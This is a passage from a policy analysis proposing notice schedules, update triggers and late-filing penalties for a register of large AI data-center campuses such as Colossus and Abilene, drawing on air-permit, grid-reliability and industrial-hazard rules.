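A single filing would have been more accurate if it had included a schedule. Crusoe planned to finish by mid-2026, so the register would have shown the last two buildings as finished about four months early. A bigger risk is that the plan grows after the company files. In May 2024, crews cleared land only for the two northern buildings. If Crusoe had registered just those two, the entry would have stayed at a quarter of the campus's final size.

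If developers file by phase, the filing date depends on what they call a phase. Crusoe counts the last six buildings as one phase, so a notice at the end of that phase would have left four working buildings off the register for months. A building is a better unit because the developer can't redefine it as easily.

Percentage rules allow larger unreported additions as a site grows. The last two buildings at Abilene added a third to its capacity, so the 50% rule would not have required a notice for them. Under the 25% rule, the owner of the finished campus could add almost 255,000 H100e without reporting it, which is five times the amount that makes a new site register. A fixed reporting threshold avoids this problem, but Oracle would have had to file about every three weeks while it was installing racks.

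The best design probably combines a list of planned buildings with a rule for unlisted growth. The first notice would list every planned building with its expected dates, and the company would confirm each one within 30 days of its opening. The company could also have to file an update when growth that isn't on the list reaches 25% or 10^20 OP/s since the last notice, whichever is smaller. The fixed amount is the smaller of the two for sites above about 202,000 H100e. The company would report smaller changes in a yearly confirmation.

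The authority also learns about later phases from the list. Epoch estimates that Buildings 3 and 4, which brought the site above 10^21 OP/s, took about 16 months to go from land clearing to operation. Even if Crusoe had added them to the list only when clearing began, the authority would have had well over a year to prepare.

### Phased projects under New Source Review

New Source Review (NSR), the federal air-permit program, has rules for projects built in stages. Under 40 CFR 52.21, a company loses its approval to build if it doesn't commence construction within 18 months, stops work for 18 months or more, or doesn't finish within a reasonable time. It can get an extension if it shows good reason. State rules such as the Illinois Pollution Control Board's *Permit Expiration* use nearly the same wording.

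A project with several phases could easily lose its approval under these limits, because years may pass between phases. The federal rule therefore does not count the time between approved phases. The company must commence each phase within 18 months of that phase's projected and approved commencement date.

A large new source of pollution must use the "best available control technology", which the permitting agency determines case by case. The best technology may change before the last phase starts, so the agency must review its decision at least 18 months before construction of each independent phase begins. The owner may have to show that the earlier decision is still adequate.

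Suppose a company gets approval on January 1, 2027, for two turbine halls, and the second has an approved start date of January 1, 2031. The company must commence the first hall by July 1, 2028, 18 months after approval. If the company plans to start the second hall on time, the agency must review its controls by July 1, 2029. If the second hall is late, the company has until July 1, 2032, to commence it. In March 1980, the EPA was already answering questions about how the 18 months apply to later phases and what happens when a company wants to change a start date.

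Listing a separate date for each phase would work well in a register, because one notice could cover a whole campus and a delay to one building wouldn't cast doubt on the rest of the entry.

The repeated technology review would need more adaptation. A register has no technical standard to review, but a developer's first guess about chips may be years old by the time it fills the last building. The chip owner should therefore update the chip model and planned OP/s for each phase. It would be better to do this when ordering that phase's chips than 18 months ahead. At Colossus 2, xAI was running its third block of capacity 472 days after it started clearing land, so a review 18 months before that block would have come before any work on the site was visible.

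A company that builds on an expired air permit is breaking the law, but a company whose register entry is out of date should not lose its approval and should only have to file again.

NSR's closer equivalent to registration applies to changes at existing plants that the owner considers too small to need a full permit. If the projected increase in emissions is at least half of what counts as significant, the owner must record the planned change, and why it needs no permit, before starting to build. The owner must then track emissions for five years, or ten if the change increases the plant's capacity. The owner of a power-plant boiler must also send the record to the EPA before building, but doesn't have to wait for an answer. In an AI register with a growth limit of 10^20 OP/s, the chip owner could keep a similar record of any change that adds at least half the limit, or about 25,000 H100e,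 for inspectors to read later.

Another provision prevents companies from using temporary limits to avoid review. If a plant avoided the full program by accepting a limit, such as shorter operating hours, and that limit is later relaxed, the rule treats the plant as if construction had not started. A company that stays off an AI register by leaving a hall empty should likewise have to give full notice before it fills the hall.

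NSR also lets a plant operate under a ten-year emissions cap for the whole site, so that the owner doesn't need a major permit for each change that keeps emissions below the cap. An AI company could declare a maximum capacity in the same way and report again only if it wanted to exceed that maximum. But NSR bases the cap on past emissions, and a new campus has no operating history to base one on. Without some limit on what they could declare, companies would declare very high maximums to avoid filing again, and the register would contain little information about what is actually running.

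### New chips in the same halls

Capacity can grow a lot without any construction. Colossus 1 has two generations of hardware, so its record in Epoch AI shows how much difference newer chips make. Dividing computing capacity by IT power gives these figures for the older H100s and H200s and for the B200s that xAI added in July 2025:

- Older chips: 200,000 ÷ 278 MW ≈ 719 H100e per MW
- B200s: 76,000 ÷ 62 MW ≈ 1,226 H100e per MW

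If the owner replaced all the older chips with B200s and kept their power use at 278 MW, the new chips would provide about 341,000 H100e, 70% more than the old ones. The whole site would grow from 276,000 to about 417,000 H100e.

Nvidia's Rubin chips would make a larger difference. Epoch's projection for the expansion next to Abilene implies about 2,204 H100e per MW. At that ratio, Colossus 1 could hold about 749,000 H100e on its present 340 MW. The site has never been above 10^21 OP/s, but replacing the older chips on about 155 MW, a little over half of their power, with Rubin chips would take it past that threshold.

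This upgrade is hypothetical. In September 2026, Elon Musk still listed the original chips at Colossus 1, according to *Elon Musk's SpaceXAI to add another 660,000 AI GPUs this year* in Tom's Hardware. The Rubin figure is also a projection, and denser racks might need new pipes and wiring. But a chip owner could do most of this work inside the building, where satellites can't see it.

| Trigger | Would it catch the upgrade? |
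|---|---|
| Decision to build | Only if chip orders for the site count |
| Permit application | Probably not, unless the interior work needs a permit |
| Start of construction | Only if stripping out old equipment counts |
| Energization | No, because the building already has power |
| Threshold in megawatts | No, because the power stays the same |
| Threshold in OP/s | Yes |

Some companies' own figures can also miss a chip upgrade. SpaceX, which now owns xAI, reports its AI capacity to investors as "nameplate compute draw", the number of installed chips multiplied by their power use (Heffernan, *SpaceX*). That figure would not change if the company replaced its old chips with fewer, faster ones that use the same total power.

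The authority therefore needs updates in OP/s even if planned sites have to register based on megawatts. The chip owner should provide them, because the utility would see at most a temporary drop in load while crews changed the racks. Under the growth rule above, the B200s added in 2025 would have required an update, since they increased the site's capacity by 38%.

### NERC's advice on qualified changes

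Grid planners face a similar problem when a data center changes after they have studied it. In May 2026, the grid reliability organization NERC sent them an alert, NERC's *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026). It advised regional planners to revise their definition of a "qualified change", which is a change that requires new reliability studies. The definition should cover:

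- growth of the computational load;
- changes to the settings or configuration of the electrical supply equipment or of the equipment that uses the power;
- repurposing of the site for a "significantly different application", such as AI training at a former cryptocurrency mine.

The alert is advice, and companies face no penalty for ignoring it. It was NERC's highest level of alert, though, and recipients had to report by August 3 on what they were doing about it. Morgan Lewis' *NERC Alert Moves Data Centers From Emerging Risks to Planning Obligations* points out that the alert creates no direct duties for data centers. Instead, NERC asks the planners to get updated information from the sites, including their expected growth and use.

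This is a useful model because it covers more than size. An upgrade that leaves the load unchanged could still be a qualified change, since chips are equipment that uses power. But the alert doesn't specify how much the load must grow or how different a new application must be, so planners in two regions could treat the same change differently. A national AI register should set numerical thresholds, such as the growth limits suggested above.

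An AI register should also specify which changes of use count. NERC wants planners to ask separately about AI training and inference, which means running finished models for users. It doesn't say whether switching from one to the other counts as repurposing. Companies may move chips between the two from day to day, so the register could cover only switches to training that involve at least 10^20 OP/s and are expected by the company using the chips to last more than 30 days. Frontier training runs take months, so they would still be covered.

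### A new tenant at Colossus 1

xAI built Colossus 1 for its own Grok models. On May 6, 2026, Anthropic announced that it would use all of the site's capacity and would have access within the month. SpaceX had struggled with delays in communication between Colossus 1 and its other data centers and with mismatched chips, according to Constantin (2026), in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*, which cites Bloomberg. The Deep Dive's *SpaceX S-1 Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $1.25 Billion a Month* reports that SpaceX was moving its training to Colossus 2 and that Anthropic would mainly use the new capacity for inference.

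The change therefore affected both who used the site and what they used it for, but no registration trigger based on physical changes would have caught it. Epoch AI notes that a satellite image from June 15 showed no major changes since February apart from some solar panels.

Anthropic and SpaceX announced the deal themselves and had to describe it to investors because both were about to sell shares to the public, but the public record is still hard to follow. Under the terms in SpaceX's prospectus, quoted by Willison (2026), the price was $1.25 billion a month through May 2029 and either side could leave on 90 days' notice. The companies then amended the agreements several times. According to IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'*, Anthropic's later filing lists a price of about $3.1 billion a month once it has all the capacity, and cancellation notice cannot be given until January 2027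 for one agreement and March 2027 for the other. SpaceX's third-quarter report identified its largest customer only as "Customer B". Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic and SpaceX*, found the amended terms on file at only one of the two companies.

The chip owner should report a change of tenant, because it signed the contract, is already on the register, and will still be there when the tenant leaves. The new tenant should then confirm the entry and state what it will use the chips for, since the owner may not know.

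For sites under construction, 30 days is enough time to correct a notice. At a running site, a new tenant can start sooner than that. If SpaceX and Anthropic signed on May 6 at the latest, a notice due within 30 days could have arrived as late as June 5, but Epoch assumes that Anthropic was using the site by June 1. A better deadline would be 14 days after signing or before the tenant runs its first workload, whichever comes first. SpaceX would then have had to file by May 20.

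The same 14-day deadline should apply when either side cancels. With a 90-day notice period, the authority would have at least 76 days to find out who will use the chips next. This could soon matter at Colossus 1. Infobae's *Anthropic pagará hasta USD 120.500 millones a SpaceX por cómputo* (2026) found no report of a cancellation by mid-November, but mentioned an unconfirmed claim that the arrangement would end by mid-2027.

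A site can also have several tenants. Willison added in June that Anthropic had booked capacity in Colossus 2 as well, and that Google was buying capacity from xAI. Heffernan puts Google's share at about 110,000 chips from October 2026. Cloud companies can have thousands of customers, so the owner should only have to name those with at least 10^20 OP/s reserved for them (about 20,000 Blackwell chips), a threshold Google's share would far exceed.

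Leased chips need a separate rule. IBTimes UK describes Anthropic Direct, a program in which Anthropic leases chips itself and places them in data centers that other companies run for it. The legal owner of the chips may then be a finance company that knows little about the site, so the company that controls the chips under the lease should report. If the chips are sold, the seller should remain responsible for the entry until the buyer has filed.

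### Abandoned phases

Developers sometimes pause or cancel later phases, and the register then overstates planned capacity. NSR's 18-month limit is too long for AI campuses, since xAI built most of Colossus 2 in less time, and six months would be more suitable. If work on a phase hasn't started six months after its expected date, or has stopped for six months, the authority would mark the phase as dormant and leave it out of the planned total. The second phase of Microsoft's Wisconsin campus, which the company paused in January 2025, would have become dormant that July unless work had resumed. A developer with a good reason for the delay could keep the phase active by giving a new date.

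A dormant phase should stay on the register because the land, permits and power contract may still be in place, and work could resume quickly. The developer would have to give a new notice 60 days before restarting work. Without that requirement, a company could list ten buildings it has no firm plans for and later build any of them without further warning.

To withdraw a phase from the register, the developer would state that it has cancelled the work and say what happened to the land, the power contract and any chips it had ordered. Crusoe, for example, would withdraw only the buildings it had dropped from its Goodnight project. Losing a tenant would not be sufficient grounds for withdrawal, because the developer may find another, as Crusoe did for the expansion next to Abilene. Buildings already in use would stay on the register until the site had been below the exit threshold for long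 enough.

Some developers will go bankrupt or stop answering letters. If a phase has been dormant for 18 months and the developer doesn't reply, the authority could check a recent satellite image, ask the utility whether the power contract is still in force, and close the entry itself. A buyer of the land who wants to continue the project would then have to register it as a new site.

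## Combining triggers and checking the dates

The table below compares the five trigger events at the three test sites. Each site column gives the date notice would have been due and, in parentheses, the lead time before the site crossed 10^20 OP/s. "No date" means public records don't show when the event happened.

| Trigger event | Colossus 1 | Colossus 2 | Abilene | False entries | Ways to avoid or delay it | Available proof |
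|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision to build | No date, by Apr 24, 2024 (131 days or more) | No date, by Feb 28, 2025 (233 days or more) | No date, by May 31, 2024 (483 days or more) | Some, from dropped plans | Easy: postpone the formal decision | Contracts and orders, mostly after the fact |
| Permit application | Jan 2025 (4 to 5 months too late) | Jul 25, 2025, exemption request (86 days) | Jan 2025, gas plant (8 to 9 months); no date for the first air application | Many if power requests count, otherwise few | Fairly easy: use equipment on trailers | Dated files in permitting offices |
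| Start of construction | Apr 24, 2024 (131 days) | Feb 28, 2025 (233 days) | May 31, 2024 (483 days) | Few | Hard on open land, easier indoors | Satellite images |
| Energization | Between June and Aug 11, 2024 (22 to 93 days) | Between Sep 8 and Oct 19, 2025 (0 to 41 days) | About Jun 1, 2025 (117 days) | Very few | Harder to check with on-site power | Utility or turbine records |
| Threshold crossing | Sep 2, 2024 (none) | Oct 19, 2025 (none) | Sep 26, 2025 (none) | Very few | Easy for a while: leave out some racks | Purchase records and inspection |

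Outsiders can't date the decision to build at any of the three sites, and other records are poor substitutes. SemiAnalysis (2025), a research firm, dates xAI's purchase of the Colossus 2 warehouse to March 7, 2025, a week after Epoch AI's date for the first land clearing. A rule that took the purchase as proof of the decision would have required notice later than a rule based on construction.

If a rule can use only one event, the start of construction is the best compromise between early notice and easy proof. A rule with two notices can require rough information early and precise information later.

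### Existing rules with two stages

The European Union has rules of this kind for preventing industrial accidents. *Directive 2012/18/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2012), known as Seveso III, applies to sites that hold large quantities of dangerous substances. The operator must tell the authority which substances it will hold, in what quantity and form, what it will do with them and what is nearby. For a new site, the notice is due "a reasonable period of time prior to the start of construction or operation". The word "or" seems to let a member state require only one notice, before either construction or operation.

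Regulation 6 of Britain's *Control of Major Accident Hazards Regulations 2015* requires a notice before construction starts and another before operation starts. The second is needed only if details in the first were missing or have changed, according to *Control of Major Accidents*, an industry guide from Oil and Gas UK Environmental Legislation. The normal notice period before construction is three to six months, according to the guide.

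At Colossus 1, that period would have put the notice between October 24, 2023, and January 24, 2024. That is 222 to 314 days before the threshold crossing, enough time for an authority to prepare inspections. But Hetzner (2024) dates xAI's founding to July 2023, so the earliest date would have required the company to file when it was about three months old. A "reasonable" period also leaves room to argue about whether a notice is late. A fixed number of days would work better for an AI register, because a daily fine has to start on a definite date.

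The British exception would spare few AI developers the second notice, since they often don't know the chips or the tenant when construction starts.

The European Union's Seveso III directive also covers changes at existing sites, which fall into a lower or an upper tier depending on how much of a substance they hold. Article 11 requires the operator to update its notice before making a change that could move the site to the other tier. An AI register with thresholds at 10^20 and 10^21 OP/s could copy this rule. The owner of Colossus 1 would then have to report an upgrade to Rubin chips before installing them if the upgrade would take the site above the higher threshold.

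The older licensing route in US nuclear law requires permission in two stages. A company gets a construction permit based on a preliminary design and later applies for an operating license with the final design, so it risks finishing a plant that it can't run. The alternative is a combined license for construction and operation, under which the Nuclear Regulatory Commission checks before fuel loading that the finished plant meets the criteria in the license. The combined license works best when the design is complete before construction. An AI campus fits the older route better, since its chips are often chosen late. A register can collect information at the same two stages without requiring permission at either.

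The AI Now Institute's *Require Comprehensive Reporting* proposes two stages of reporting for data centers. Before any data center starts operating, the company would enter its projected water use, energy use, emissions and jobs in a public database, along with the names of its developer, operators, end users, financiers and any shell companies. After the data center opens, the company would report actual water and energy use every month and the companies involved every year.

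The list of names would help an authority connect an unfamiliar applicant, such as xAI's affiliate in Southaven, with its parent company. But the proposal has no size threshold and doesn't specify how long before operation a company must file, so a company could file the day before its data center opened. Companies also wouldn't have to report anything about chips or computing capacity. The institute would require an environmental impact statement for every data center, which would probably reveal projects earlier but would also bring the system closer to licensing.

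### An illustrative schedule

A register of AI campuses could use three kinds of filing:

| Filing | Due | Who files | Main contents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provisional notice | 14 days after the first binding commitment or 60 days before physical work starts, whichever is earlier | Developer | Location, parent company, planned megawatts at full build-out, list of buildings with dates, chip owner and user if known |
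| Confirmation | 30 days before the first computing load | Chip owner, with the facility operator | Chip models and numbers, OP/s at 8 bits, power sources, user, expected date of the threshold crossing |
| Capacity update | 30 days after each listed building opens, 30 days before the site passes 10^21 OP/s, and after unlisted growth of 25% or 10^20 OP/s | Chip owner | Installed and usable OP/s |

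The schedule would apply to sites with at least 20 MW of planned IT power and either liquid cooling or racks that can draw 20 kW, which is close to the test in Senator Sanders's bill. At the ratio of computing capacity to power that Epoch projects for the expansion next to Abilene, a site with Rubin chips would need about 23 MW to reach 10^20 OP/s. A much higher power threshold would therefore miss some sites. If the confirmation showed that a site would stay below 10^20 OP/s, the authority could remove it from the register.

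The confirmation has to come before the racks arrive. Lockwood, whose website covers supercomputers, cites Nvidia as saying that training at Colossus 1 began only 19 days after the first rack arrived. On that schedule, if the company had to file when the first rack arrived, the authority would have less than three weeks to arrange a visit before training began.

### Testing the schedule on Colossus 1

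Colossus 1 is the hardest case because xAI built it fastest.

| Date | Event | Days before the crossing |
|---|---|---|
| Feb 24, 2024, or earlier | Provisional notice due | 191 or more |
| Apr 24, 2024 | Visible work starts | 131 |
| Jul 12, 2024, or earlier | Confirmation due | 52 or more |
| Aug 11, 2024 | 25,000 chips running (Epoch's estimate) | 22 |
| Sep 2, 2024 | Site crosses 10^20 OP/s | 0 |

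The provisional notice would have left just enough time to prepare inspections. xAI could not have avoided this notice by planning only its first block of chips, because that block needed 35 MW, above the 20 MW limit.

The February date assumes that xAI had chosen the site by then. If it chose the site on April 24 and filed the same day, it would have had to wait until June 23 to start work. At the same construction speed, the crossing would have moved to November 1, and the authority would still have had 191 days.

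The confirmation date is less certain because sources disagree about when the cluster first ran. 3DTested reports that Musk turned it on in July 2024, while Hetzner reports that it came online over the Labor Day weekend, which ended on September 2. Both could be right if xAI started with a small part of the cluster. A July start would have made the confirmation due in June. The schedule uses the date of the first computing load because a company can't move that date by waiting to call the cluster "online".

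### What the schedule would cost

The paperwork would be a small expense for a company. Abilene would have needed eight filings by the end of 2026: a provisional notice, a confirmation, an update for each of the five dates when buildings opened, and one before the site passed 10^21 OP/s. At two working days each, they would have taken 16 days, for a campus that cost about $31 billion. New tenants and changes of plan would add a few more filings.

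The 60-day wait could cost much more, up to about $87 million at a site like Colossus 1 if the company wanted to start immediately.

Suppose the register has 100 sites, about as many as Epoch tracks, and each sends the regulator five filings a year. If an official needs two days to check each filing, the checks would take 1,000 working days a year, or about five full-time employees. Satellite images, secure storage and inspections would cost extra. Provisional entries for sites that are never built would add to the work, but officials could check all provisional entries less thoroughly until the developer made a firm commitment.

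### Checking dates with satellite images

Epoch AI has developed much of the method a regulator would need. It uses free, low-resolution satellite images to find out when a developer cleared the land and when the roofs went on. It then buys sharper images, or orders new ones, to count cooling units and fans. Permit documents can also show the capacity of the backup generators, although the largest AI sites increasingly have less backup power than they use at peak.

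From the cooling equipment, Epoch estimates IT power:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead accounts for heat from other sources, such as power supplies and lighting. At one of Google's buildings in Omaha, seven cooling towers gave a total cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. A permit listed their water flow as 144,480 gallons a minute. By the usual conversion, three gallons a minute correspond to one cooling tower ton, which removes 4,396 watts of heat:

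144,480 ÷ 3 × 4,396 W ≈ 212 MW

Epoch knows the true cooling capacity of only two sites, and its model's estimates were nearly perfect at both. Where Epoch had some other figure for comparison, the estimates were between 77% and 118% of that figure. But Epoch had adjusted the model partly to fit this reference data, so the errors at new sites may be larger. Product specifications suggest that the real capacity could be as low as half the estimate or as high as twice the estimate, depending on how the operator runs the equipment.

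Misidentifying the equipment can cause a bigger error. Epoch first mistook the air-cooled condensers at Microsoft's Wisconsin campus for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 GW, far too much for a building of that size. Amazon's standard data centers have no obvious fans outside, so the cooling model doesn't cover them.

Counting units is easier than estimating their capacity. SemiAnalysis counted 119 chillers at Colossus 2 on August 22, 2025, and Epoch AI counted 121 on September 8. Both put the capacity at about 200 MW, though they may have made similar assumptions about each chiller.

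Epoch AI assumes 150 days between a finished roof and first operation, but this default is much less reliable for a single building. Building 4 at Abilene had a complete roof on September 26, 2025, so the default would have put its start no later than February 23, 2026. Epoch AI now estimates May 23, at least 239 days after the roof was finished. Epoch AI would have corrected part of this error, since it delays the date when cooling is missing, and about a fifth of the building's chillers were still missing in January. But the building looked complete on March 24 and still wasn't fully operational. Colossus 1 already had a roof, so the default doesn't apply there. An authority could use the 150 days to decide when to order the next image, but not to prove that a company filed late.

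Forecasts for a whole site can also be wrong by months. In November 2025, Epoch AI expected Abilene to reach 1 GW of total facility power in July 2026. At Epoch's estimate of 147 MW per building, that required seven buildings, and the seventh probably opened around November 1, 2026.

The gaps between images limit how precisely an authority could date an event. Low-resolution images are available about every three days if the weather allows, according to Epoch AI, but sharp ones are sporadic. The two images on either side of Epoch's date for the second cluster at Colossus 2 are 83 days apart. An authority could reduce such gaps to about 30 days by ordering a sharp image every month. It would also need written instructions for reading the images, because a company could challenge an analyst's judgment in court. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth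 with Satellite Imagery* points out that Epoch's published method doesn't explain in detail how to analyze the images.

Companies' own build times are no substitute, because companies don't always say when they start counting. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives the build time of the first cluster at Colossus 2 as 91 days. If the 91 days ended on October 19, 2025, they began on July 20, almost five months after the first land clearing. A count starting at the land clearing would end on May 30, two months before the state was told of any turbines in Southaven. SpaceX must therefore have started counting at some later stage of the work.

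The company also reports that, after the first cluster, it brought the second online in 64 days. If those days began on October 19, the second cluster was running by December 22, 105 days before Epoch's date, and Colossus 2 would have crossed 10^21 OP/s in 2025. But the cooling for the second cluster was still incomplete in the January image, so the 64 days may have begun later.

### The gigawatt claim of January 2026

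On January 17, 2026, Musk wrote on X that Colossus 2 was operational and the world's first gigawatt training cluster, with an upgrade to 1.5 GW due in April. Teslarati reported the gigawatt figure as fact. Two days later, Epoch replied that the site didn't have enough cooling to run 550,000 Blackwell chips at full power, even in winter. Epoch put the cooling capacity at about 350 MW and expected the site to reach a gigawatt in May, according to 3DTested's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity* (2026).

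SpaceX's June filing makes it possible to check both figures. The company lists the first cluster at Colossus 2 at about 110,000 processors and 210 MW of "compute power", which Epoch takes to mean the power for the AI servers alone. At that ratio, the number of chips does match a gigawatt:

550,000 ÷ 110,000 × 210 MW = 1,050 MW

But the site also had to cool the chips. Epoch adds 14% for other computing equipment, which brings the first cluster to 239 MW. At the same power per chip, 350 MW of cooling is enough for about 160,000 chips, less than a third of the 550,000. Even if Epoch's cooling estimate was half the true figure, 700 MW would not have been enough.

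The filing also contradicts the January claim. By June 1, xAI had brought two clusters online at Colossus 2, with 210 and 220 MW, and SpaceX still described the next 400 MW as a future expansion. SpaceX put the two Colossus sites "collectively" at about 1.0 GW. Anthropic had put Colossus 1 at more than 300 MW in May, so more than four months after Musk's post, Colossus 2 had less than 700 MW. SpaceX nevertheless called xAI the first company to deploy a gigawatt-scale training cluster in the same filing.

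Musk's post named only Colossus 2, where Epoch's record shows 239 MW of IT power on January 13. A more generous reading would also count the other Colossus site, assume the second cluster at Colossus 2 was already running in January, and include power for cooling and losses. With Epoch's figures and its default PUE of 1.4, that gives (340 + 490) × 1.4 ≈ 1,160 MW.

If the register's threshold had been 10^21 OP/s, an authority that believed the claim would have listed the site at about 1.4 million H100e, well above the threshold, 79 days before Epoch's crossing date. The satellite images were enough to reject the gigawatt figure, but not to determine whether the site had crossed 10^21 OP/s. At the first cluster's ratio, 350 MW of cooling supports about 407,000 H100e, which is below the threshold, but the site could have been above it if the estimate was 40% too low. A capacity update with the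 numbers of installed and usable chips would have given the authority a specific statement to check against purchase records.

### Utility, turbine and chip-sales records

Utility records could have been misleading about when Colossus 1 was energized, because its on-site substation joined the main grid only in 2025, the year after xAI switched on the cluster. Two of the three Colossus data centers operate off the grid, according to measuredai's newsletter article *xAI's Colossus Cluster*.

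For sites like these, the turbine supplier may have the best records. SemiAnalysis found that about 400 MW of the 600 MW turbine fleet owned by Solaris Energy Infrastructure, a listed company, was serving xAI in 2025. Solaris had about 1,140 MW on order or in service for xAI, with around 240 MW at Colossus 1 and the rest for a joint venture between the two companies. Those figures show how much power xAI planned to use, but the authority would need each turbine's delivery and commissioning dates to find out when a site could start.

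An authority can use chip sales to check whether the register is missing sites. Epoch AI multiplies the number of AI chips sold each quarter by their rated power, then by 2.5 to account for servers, networks, cooling and other equipment. It estimates that all the chips sold by major manufacturers as of 2025 would need about 30 GW. The authority could do a similar calculation in OP/s for domestic sales, subtract exports and retired chips, and compare the result with the register. A large gap would suggest missing sites but wouldn't show where they are, so the authority would have to ask sellers for delivery addresses.

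The sales figures also have to be independent of the site estimates. Epoch bases its figures for xAI's chips on its analysis of xAI's data centers, so using them to confirm the size of Colossus would be circular. Delivery records from Nvidia or the companies that assemble its servers would avoid this.

### Penalties for late notice

A fine for late notice has to exceed what the company gains by filing late. A company that files on the day it starts work, instead of 60 days earlier, avoids a wait that could cost $87 million at a site like Colossus 1, or about $1.45 million a day. The table compares this gain with several daily fines.

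| Fine | Amount per day at Colossus 1 | Total for 60 days |
|---|---|---|
| Mississippi's maximum in the water-permit case | $25,000 | $1.5 million |
| Senator Warner's S. 5054 | Up to $100,000 | $6 million |
| Representative Vindman's bill | Up to $1 million | $60 million |
| 0.05% of the site's planned cost | About $2.65 million | $159 million |

The fixed amounts, which lawmakers set for other duties, are all below the possible gain. They would also deter less at larger sites, where each day of waiting costs more. A fine set as a percentage of the planned cost grows with the site, but the 0.05% rate is enough only if the authority catches most late filers. If it caught half of them, the average fine across all late filers would be about $80 million, slightly less than the gain. Detection should be fairly reliable on open land, but a retrofit may need a higher rate.

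Fines should be smaller for smaller failures. A company that sends a capacity update a week late gains little, so a fixed fine with a short grace period would be enough. The authority could also reduce the fine for a company that reports its own mistake, and reserve the highest fines for those that knowingly give false dates or chip numbers.

AI Now would go further and revoke a data center's permit or operating license if the company failed to disclose the required information. Companies take such risks seriously; The Decoder reports that SpaceX told investors that injunctions or revoked permits could harm its AI business. But no federal permit process covers every data center, so at many sites a federal authority would have nothing to revoke. Closing a site over a late form would also turn registration into a kind of license. Instead, the authority could ask a court to order the company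 to file, with the daily fine continuing until it does.
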